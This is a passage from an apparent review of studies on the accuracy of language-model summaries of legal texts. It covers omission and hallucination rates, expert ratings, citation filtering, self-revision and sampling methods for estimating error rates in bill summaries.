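| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 58.1 | 54.7 | 943 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.3 | 49.4 | 53.8 | 712 |
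| GPT-oss 20B (open) | 61.5 | 49.2 | 52.8 | 391 |

Dou and colleagues conclude that models omit key information more often than they hallucinate. The recall figures are good evidence of omission, but the precision figures are much weaker evidence of hallucination, since a value that the expert left out may still be correct.

One of their printed examples, the case of a Palestinian woman in immigration detention, shows the problem. The expert's summary stops at 1 July 2025, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both report that the district judge sent the matter back to a magistrate judge on 16 July. Two models are unlikely to have invented the same order, but it counts against the precision of both. In another example, a model searching the file of a case about Idaho's abortion law recorded that each party would pay its own legal fees. The display labels this "Hallucination" because the expert's summary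 lists no settlement terms, though parties often agree to this when they drop a case.

### Which facts the models left out

The models did best on items with one short answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1 for the filing date and 0.80 for the judge's name. The five leading models scored about 0.4 to 0.5 for court rulings, the terms of court orders and the facts behind the claims, and below 0.2 for related cases, settlements and the work of court-appointed monitors.

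Settlement terms appear in only 8 of the 100 cases, so that score is rough. A plausible reason for it is that a settlement usually comes near the end of a file, so a model has fewer chances to pick it up than the parties' names, which recur throughout.

Longer files made omissions worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall fell from 64% on the shortest files to 48% on the longest, while its precision rose slightly. Over the same range, the experts' summaries grew from 470 words to 1,339, but Gemini's grew only from 405 to 560. Gemini therefore probably left out some facts because it wrote too little, rather than because it failed to find them.

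Another experiment supports this. When models read the files in pieces and filled in the checklist as they went, recall was 28 points higher on average than in the five leading models' summaries, and 37 points higher for settlements. The comparison is uneven because a checklist can be as long as it needs to be, but it suggests that the models could have found much of what they left out. However, wrong values tended to stay once entered. On 40 cases, one model working in pieces filled in 188 items that the expert's summary left empty, compared with 107 for GPT-4.1 reading each file whole.

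The scoring is only moderately precise. Four trained undergraduates listed the checklist values in 40 expert summaries. On the ten longest, their lists agreed with one another at an F1 of 83.6. GPT-5's lists agreed with theirs at 72.2, and those of four open models at 62 to 69. The students had started from GPT-5's lists and corrected them, which probably raised its score. When comparing two lists of values, the models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. When comparing single values, the best model matched the students' verdict on 74% of 50 pairs. A gap of a point or two between models therefore means little.

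### Ratings by legally trained readers

For *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization*, a law graduate with two years' professional experience rated 40 summaries of ten Indian judgments on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each one. Judgments in the test set average about 4,500 words.

| Model and language | Factual consistency | Important information | Fluency |
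|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, English | 3.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| The same, with further training on legal text | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| mT5-large, Hindi | 3.8 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| The same, with further training on legal text | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The English summaries got full marks for fluency even where the expert found them least consistent with the judgment, so fluency did not indicate accuracy. The Hindi summaries scored slightly higher on consistency, but a different model wrote them, so the difference may not be due to language. With one rater and ten judgments, a gain of half a point could also be due to chance.

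The expert noted that some Hindi summaries by mT5-large mentioned the Supreme Court when the judgment didn't, and that the English summaries captured the final ruling well but sometimes missed facts and statutes. Elsewhere in the same project, T5-large referred to "the Supreme Court of Bombay", which doesn't exist. These models are all small and date from 2024 or earlier. The expert didn't rate GPT-4, the only large model in the study.

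In *BRIEFME*, Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) gave models the narrower task of writing section headings for US Supreme Court briefs, in which lawyers argue one side of a case. Each heading had to condense its section's argument. An LLM judge, o3-mini, and human assessors with relevant expertise scored the headings from 1 to 5. The humans often disagreed, and some gave reasons so generic that the researchers suspected them of using AI.

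An author with legal training then graded how fair each rating was, with the order shuffled and the reasons reworded to hide their origin. The LLM judge's ratings averaged 4.6 out of 5 for fairness, while the averages for the human assessors ranged from 2.4 to 4.2. When the author reviewed 105 model-written headings, those that the judge had scored 4 or 5 were clearly better than those scored 3 or less, but the difference between a 4 and a 5 was hard to see.

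GPT-4o's headings averaged 4.3 and the lawyers' averaged 4.0, even though the researchers had removed the lawyers' headings that scored 3 or lower. On 168 briefs from February 2025 or later, which the models can't have seen in training, GPT-4o's headings averaged 4.3 and the lawyers' 3.5. This is good evidence that the model wrote effective headings, but the scale rewards persuasive legal argument, so a heading that overstates its section could still score well.

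Woo and colleagues also measured faithfulness with SummaC, the entailment score. One version of SummaC gave sentences copied at random from the section 90 out of 100, and another gave them 35. Because copied sentences are always in the source, these scores can't be turned into an error rate either.

### Claims, sentences and whole summaries

The table sets these results beside two from earlier sections.

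| Study | Source | Age of the models | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | EU acts | 2026 | Claim | 21% unsupported, against 15% in official summaries |
| Dou and colleagues | US case files | 2025 | Checklist value | 41% to 51% of the expert's values missing (commercial models) |
| Ramprasad and colleagues | US bills | 2023 or earlier | Sentence | 11% with an unsupported statement |
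| Heddaya and colleagues | US Supreme Court opinions | 2023 | Whole summary | About 20% of Mistral 7B's with an error |
| *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* | Indian judgments | 2024 or earlier | Rating of a summary | 3.5 to 4.2 out of 5 for consistency |

The automatic check is evidently much stricter than the attorneys were, so the percentages alone don't show that models have got worse. If each sentence in the model-written summaries held two claims, and 21% of claims failed independently of one another, about 38% of sentences would contain a failure, more than three times the attorneys' figure for bills. On the same assumptions, 28% of the sentences in the official EU summaries would also contain a failure.

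The unit of counting also affects how much of a partly correct statement counts as wrong. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, which presents a review tool and reports no error rates, gives the example of a summary that mentions a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The testimony supports the amount but doesn't specify life insurance. Someone counting sentences would record one error. Someone counting claims might record one correct claim and one unsupported one, and a program that checks numbers would find no error.

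Error rates can also differ greatly between kinds of content. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted legal references from 50 judgments, which is a simpler task than summarising them. Annotators rejected 31 of the 264 references, or 12%. They rejected 69% of the references to legal principles, partly because some were phrases that appear in the judgment but aren't recognised principles, and under 5% of all other references. An automatic filter then caught 29 of the 31 but also removed seven valid references.

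Source length probably has the most consistent effect on summary quality across these studies. Recall dropped on long case files, and Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with science papers. LLM judges rated the human-written summaries as more faithful than the model-written ones by 0.26 points for the shortest third of papers and 0.57 points for the longest third.

### Older and newer models on the same cases

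Few of these studies tested an older and a newer model in the same way. The clearest comparison is between GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and GPT-5, from August 2025, on the US case files. Their F1 scores were almost equal, at 53.8 and 54.7. GPT-5's summaries included more of the expert's facts, but they were about a third longer, and a smaller share of their contents matched the expert's.

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 on long files, which the averages don't show. On the 20 longest cases, its recall was 50.7%, against 39.8% for GPT-4.1, and its precision was slightly higher, even though the researchers had to trim its input because it accepts less text. On the shortest cases, GPT-5 wrote 960 words where the expert wrote 470, which largely explains its low precision there.

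This is evidence of better coverage rather than fewer false statements. To measure progress on faithfulness, researchers would have to check older models' summaries against the source texts, as was done for EU acts.

### What carries over to statutes

The EU results are the most relevant to bills, because EU acts also set out duties, permissions, definitions and dates. They suggest that models from 2026 still make more unsupported statements about legislation than careful human writers do. The gap may be a different size for bills, because most US bills lack the opening recitals that explain an EU act's purpose, and many bills depend on the laws they amend.

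Court cases are a weaker guide to how well models summarise statutes. A judgment describes what happened to particular people, so a summary can follow the order of events, but the meaning of a statute depends on how its rules and exceptions fit together. The nearest thing to a statute in a case file is a court order, which states who must do what and for how long. The models had middling scores on orders, well below their scores on dates and names, which may mean that rules are harder to summarise than simple facts. However, the scores may also be lower because the terms of an order can be spread over many filings, whereas a bill is one document.

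The omission rates for court cases can't be applied to bills, partly because an omission can matter more in a statute. A summary of a judgment can leave out a related case and still describe the ruling correctly, but leaving an exception out of a summary of a statute changes the rule. Exceptions often appear late in bills, as settlements do in case files, but none of these studies tested whether models miss exceptions as often as they miss settlements.

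## Producing and reviewing a summary that can be relied on

A summary of a bill can contain a false statement or leave out an exception. No single check reliably finds both kinds of error, so the procedure below combines several. Researchers have tested some of the steps, mostly on other kinds of text, but apparently not the whole sequence.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Give the model the whole bill and the text of any law it amends | Experiments on legal questions and court files |
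| 2. Have it list actors, duties, amounts, dates and exceptions, with section numbers, before it writes | Experiment, with a small gain |
| 3. Require a section number for each sentence | Sensible practice |
| 4. Check names, numbers and citations | Experiments on legal texts |
| 5. Check each claim and correct those that fail | Experiments with mixed results, few of them on legislation |
| 6. Send the result to a human reader | Sensible practice, given how many errors the automatic checks miss |

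### Preparing the draft

The prompt should label which text is the bill and which is existing law, and the existing law has to be the right version. In the *NitiBench+* test on Thai law, models used whichever version they received, even the wrong one.

Cutting the source to fit a model's limit also makes the summary worse. Dou and colleagues had to trim the longest court files for some models. Gemma 3 27B, which accepts about 128,000 tokens, scored 53.8 on their checklist for files of about 32,000 tokens but 34.1 for files of about 512,000. GPT-4.1, which could accept the longest files whole, fell from 57.9 to 47.3. Longer files evidently lower scores even when a model receives the full text, but truncation probably explains much of Gemma's larger drop.

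For the example bill, the list in step 2 would look like this, with sentence numbers because the bill has no sections:

| Who | Rule | What | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Labor | Must | Award grants to states, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce | Sentence 1 |
| Each state | May not | Receive more than $5,000,000 | Sentence 2 |
| States that have received section 12 funds | Not eligible | Grants | Sentence 3 |

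The model then writes from the list:

> The Secretary of Labor must award grants to states, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce (sentence 1). Each state can receive up to $5 million (sentence 2). States that have received funds under section 12 are not eligible (sentence 3).

Having to fill in the "Rule" column makes it harder to misstate a duty as a permission, and a row for an invented registry would have no provision to cite. The list can still be wrong, so it is worth checking before the model writes the summary.

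Liu and colleagues tested a similar step on five models from 2026. Before writing, the models listed the three to five most important claims in a source, with evidence for each. Readers then compared the results with human-written summaries of 120 sources, 24 of them EU acts. They judged the human summary more faithful in 68% of comparisons when the models had the ordinary prompt, and in 65% when the models made the list first. They judged it more informative in 71% and 66%. The models' improvement is small enough to be partly chance. Detailed instructions seem to matter at least as much, because the human summary won 74% of the comparisons on faithfulness when the prompt was a single sentence.

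For a long bill, it's probably better to ask the model for one kind of item at a time. Dou and colleagues got more accurate lists from GPT-4.1 by asking about each of their 26 items separately, though they didn't test summaries written from those lists. In *From Judgments to Issues*, a single prompt produced answers that were too brief and missed issues in longer judgments. The researchers therefore had the model identify the issues first, then return to the full judgment for the details of each.

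The section numbers in step 3 let a reviewer find the support for a sentence in seconds. They also show which sections the summary doesn't cite, which are a good place to look for omissions. But a genuine reference doesn't prove that the sentence is right. When the model in *From Judgments to Issues* explained why a judge had cited a source, experts found about one in five explanations wrong.

### Filtering out invented citations

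The name and number check should come before the claim check because it is cheap and a person can confirm its results quickly. *From Judgments to Issues*, published in July 2026, gives a recent measure of how well such a check works on legal citations. Its system splits Italian tax judgments into separate legal issues. For each issue, the model DeepSeek V3 records the facts, the sources cited, the judge's reasoning and the outcome, and writes a short summary. A program then looks for each cited source in the judgment:

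1. It searches for the wording of the citation, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation.
2. If that fails, it converts the citations in both texts to standard identifiers and compares them.
3. If that also fails, it looks for the document's number, and then for the year within 100 characters of it.

The program deletes any citation that fails all three tests. A legal principle, such as proportionality, has no number, so it must appear both in the judgment and on a list of 182 principles that two tax-law experts drew up.

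Those experts checked the results for 50 judgments. The filter cut the share of invented citations from 11.7% to 0.9%, but it also removed 3% of the valid ones. The two invented citations it missed each combined a number and year found in the judgment with the wrong court.

The model cost about $0.0035 per judgment, or roughly $1,150 for 328,605 judgments, not counting the experts' time. The experts still considered about a quarter of the surviving citations irrelevant to the issue in question, though most of these did appear in the judgment. Only 4 of the 78 issues the model extracted were absent from the judgments, but it found just 70% of the issues one expert identified and 82% of those the other did. It missed some partly because the prompt asked for only the main one or two.

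Deleting a faulty citation works in a list of citations, but in a bill summary it would leave the sentence incomplete. The program should flag the citation for a person to correct, because replacing it automatically can make an obvious error hard to notice.

### Letting the model revise its own summary

The claim check in step 5 produces a list of doubtful statements, which a model can try to correct. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen and colleagues tested a system in which the model also grades its own summary. It gives marks from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, with a short reason for each. If any mark is below 4, the model rewrites the summary using those reasons and the source, then grades the new version. It makes at most three rewrites, and if none of them scores at least 4 in every category, the program keeps the version whose lowest mark is highest.

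Across all summaries, accuracy marks rose by at most 0.5%, because most first drafts already scored above 4. Among the weak drafts, they rose by up to 33%, for example from 3 to 4 on patents. These gains are limited evidence that rewriting helps. Averages such as 3.33 and 3.67 suggest that some of the weak groups contained only a few summaries. The model also appears to have assigned the marks itself, and because the program keeps the best-graded version, marks would tend to rise even if rewriting did not improve the summaries.

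The human comparison is better evidence. Readers compared the first and final summaries of 90 documents, including 30 patents, without knowing which was which. The model had presumably revised most of the first summaries, since the system leaves good drafts unchanged. Readers preferred the final version for coverage in 97% of cases, for accuracy in 62% and for clarity in 46%. Self-revision therefore seems better at adding missing content than at removing errors.

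Nguyen and colleagues give no cost figures, but their method can put a poor draft through up to three rounds of grading and rewriting, each with the full source. In the worst case, this could cost around seven times as much as a single draft. A draft that reaches the standard after one rewrite would cost much less. The graders were also unreliable on documents averaging about 27,000 words, and patents were the only legal texts in the test.

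*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that gives the model more specific feedback. A model writes questions about the source and the summary and compares the answers. It then revises the summary using the questions the summary left unanswered and the correct answers to those the summary got wrong. For Summary A, the feedback would include "Who awards the grants?" and the answer "the Secretary of Labor".

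When the system revised patent summaries with low consistency scores, their average score rose from 0.58 to 0.86. But when it revised summaries of scientific papers regardless of their quality, consistency fell from 0.78 to 0.73. The researchers suggest a trade-off between consistency and coverage, which is plausible because the system deals with omissions before errors, and every sentence it adds can introduce a new mistake.

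Liu and colleagues had each 2026 model check its own draft for errors and omissions and then revise it. The human summary's share of wins on faithfulness fell from 68% to 64%, so the revised summaries were slightly more faithful, but the readers found them less concise. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models sometimes dropped content they were unsure of, which could easily include an exception.

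It seems safest to have the model correct only the sentences that failed, with the relevant provision quoted beside each, and then run both checks again. Rewriting the whole summary could introduce errors into sentences that were correct.

### What the human reader should read first

A reviewer should start with the bill, reading its exceptions, its definitions and any section the summary does not cite. Exceptions tend to come late in a bill, and a summary can easily omit them. Reading these parts first also prevents the summary from shaping what the reviewer looks for. This practice is sensible but untested.

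The reviewer can next read the sentences that the automatic checks flagged. For every other sentence, the reviewer can compare the actor, the verb, the amount and any condition with the cited provision, and leave edits for style until the end.

Fluency is a poor guide to where the errors are. In a human draft, a clumsy sentence may mark a place where the writer didn't understand the bill, but a model's error, such as "the Secretary of Commerce awards the grants", reads as smoothly as the correct version. Readers in the study by Liu and colleagues rated summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as less faithful than human ones but more coherent, by 0.13 to 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The models used simpler sentence structures and a less varied vocabulary, which may have made their summaries easier to read. Liu and colleagues argue that a single overall rating mixes fluency with content,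 so a review form should include a separate question about accuracy.

Reviewers also differ in skill. Of 787 people who applied to rate summaries for that study, only 167 matched the experts' ratings closely enough on a trial set of 20. Even the two attorneys who reviewed bill summaries often marked different sentences. An office could give new reviewers a similar trial set and have two people read any summary that a vote or a grant application might depend on.

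### When checking costs more than writing

The attorneys' review of 100 short bill summaries probably cost about $1,000. At $40 an hour, that would pay for about 25 hours, or 15 minutes per summary split between two readers. Most practising lawyers would charge far more per hour. The attorneys were marking unsupported sentences, so this estimate doesn't include time to search for everything a summary left out.

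Experts spend one to four hours writing a summary of each civil rights case by hand. *SG-LegalCite* (2026), a collection of citations from Singapore judgments, estimates that manual extraction takes about four to five hours per judgment. It used a model for the extraction instead and had experts validate a sample.

A model's draft saves time if

$$C + pR < W,$$

where $C$ is the time needed to check it, $p$ is the chance that it needs repair, $R$ is the time a repair takes, and $W$ is the time needed to write a summary from scratch. Suppose that an analyst needs 60 minutes to read a bill and 30 to write the summary, so $W$ is 90. A full check means reading the bill and then spending perhaps 20 minutes on comparison, so $C$ is 80. If half the drafts need a 30-minute repair, the total is 95 minutes, and the analyst would have done better to write the summary.

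If the analyst reads only the cited provisions, the total drops to 35 minutes, but they will miss any exception in a section the summary never mentions. Most of the time saved in this example comes from not reading the full bill. Using a model makes more sense when the reviewer already knows the bill, or when drafts rarely need repair.

### Judging a system by sampling

An office that can't check every summary fully can check a random sample and estimate the error rate. The first thing to settle is whether that rate refers to sentences or to whole summaries. If a share $q$ of sentences are wrong and errors are independent, the chance that a summary of $k$ sentences contains at least one is

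$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

With the 11% that attorneys found in bill summaries by older models, a four-sentence summary has a chance of $1-0.89^4$, or 37%.

A clean sample doesn't prove that a system is free of errors. If a share $p$ of all summaries are faulty, the chance of drawing $n$ good ones in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

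$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 60 summaries, this limit is $1-0.05^{1/60}$, or 4.9%. An office that publishes 10,000 summaries a year could therefore have nearly 490 faulty ones even if its sample of 60 contained none. The table also gives the limit if the sample contains one faulty summary.

| Summaries checked | Highest likely rate, none faulty | Highest likely rate, one faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
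| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

### Missed errors and clustering

These calculations assume that the reviewer notices every error. If reviewers catch only 70% of errors and raise no false alarms, an observed rate of 11% means a true rate of $0.11/0.7$, or about 16%. The chance of an error in a four-sentence summary then rises from 37% to 50%. If a reviewer recognises only 70% of faulty summaries, the limit for a clean sample of 60 rises from 4.9% to 7.0%. False alarms make the observed rate too high, and some of the sentences counted as errors in the 11% may have been accurate.

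Two reviewers working separately can estimate how many errors they missed. If one finds $a$ errors, the other finds $b$, and $m$ of these are the same, the total is roughly $ab/m$. For example, if they find six and five errors, with three in common, the estimated total is ten, although they found only eight between them. The true total will probably be higher, because both are likely to overlook the same subtle mistakes.

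Errors also cluster, since a confusing bill can produce several in one summary. For a given share of wrong sentences, clustering lowers the share of summaries with an error. Suppose half of all bills are simple, with 2% of summary sentences wrong, and half are complex, with 20% wrong. The average is 11%, but the chance of at least one error in a four-sentence summary is 33%, rather than the 37% expected if every bill had the average rate. The chance is 8% for simple bills and 59% for complex ones, so an office should sample complex bills separately, especially those that amend other laws.

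Clustering between summaries has the opposite effect on the 4.9% limit, because similar summaries provide less independent evidence. If each group in a sample has $m$ related summaries, and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors within a group, the sample is worth approximately

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent summaries. Suppose that 60 summaries cover only 15 bills, with four versions of each. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the sample is worth 24 summaries, and a clean result allows a true rate of up to about 12%. If the four versions are always right or wrong together, it is worth 15, and the limit is 18%.

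When a sample contains errors, resampling whole documents takes account of clustering. *From Judgments to Issues* uses this method for its citations. A program draws 50 judgments at random from the 50 in the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculates the error rate. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results ran from 6.6% to 17.8% for the unfiltered citations. Treating all 264 citations as independent would have given a narrower range of about 7.9% to 15.6%. The method doesn't help when a sample has no errors, because every resample would also have none.

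Results from a sample apply only to the system that produced it, so a new model or prompt needs a new sample. Even an unchanged system's output can vary. DeepSeek V3 gave different results for identical judgments, despite settings meant to prevent this. An office should therefore publish the exact text its reviewer approved, because nobody would have checked a regenerated version.
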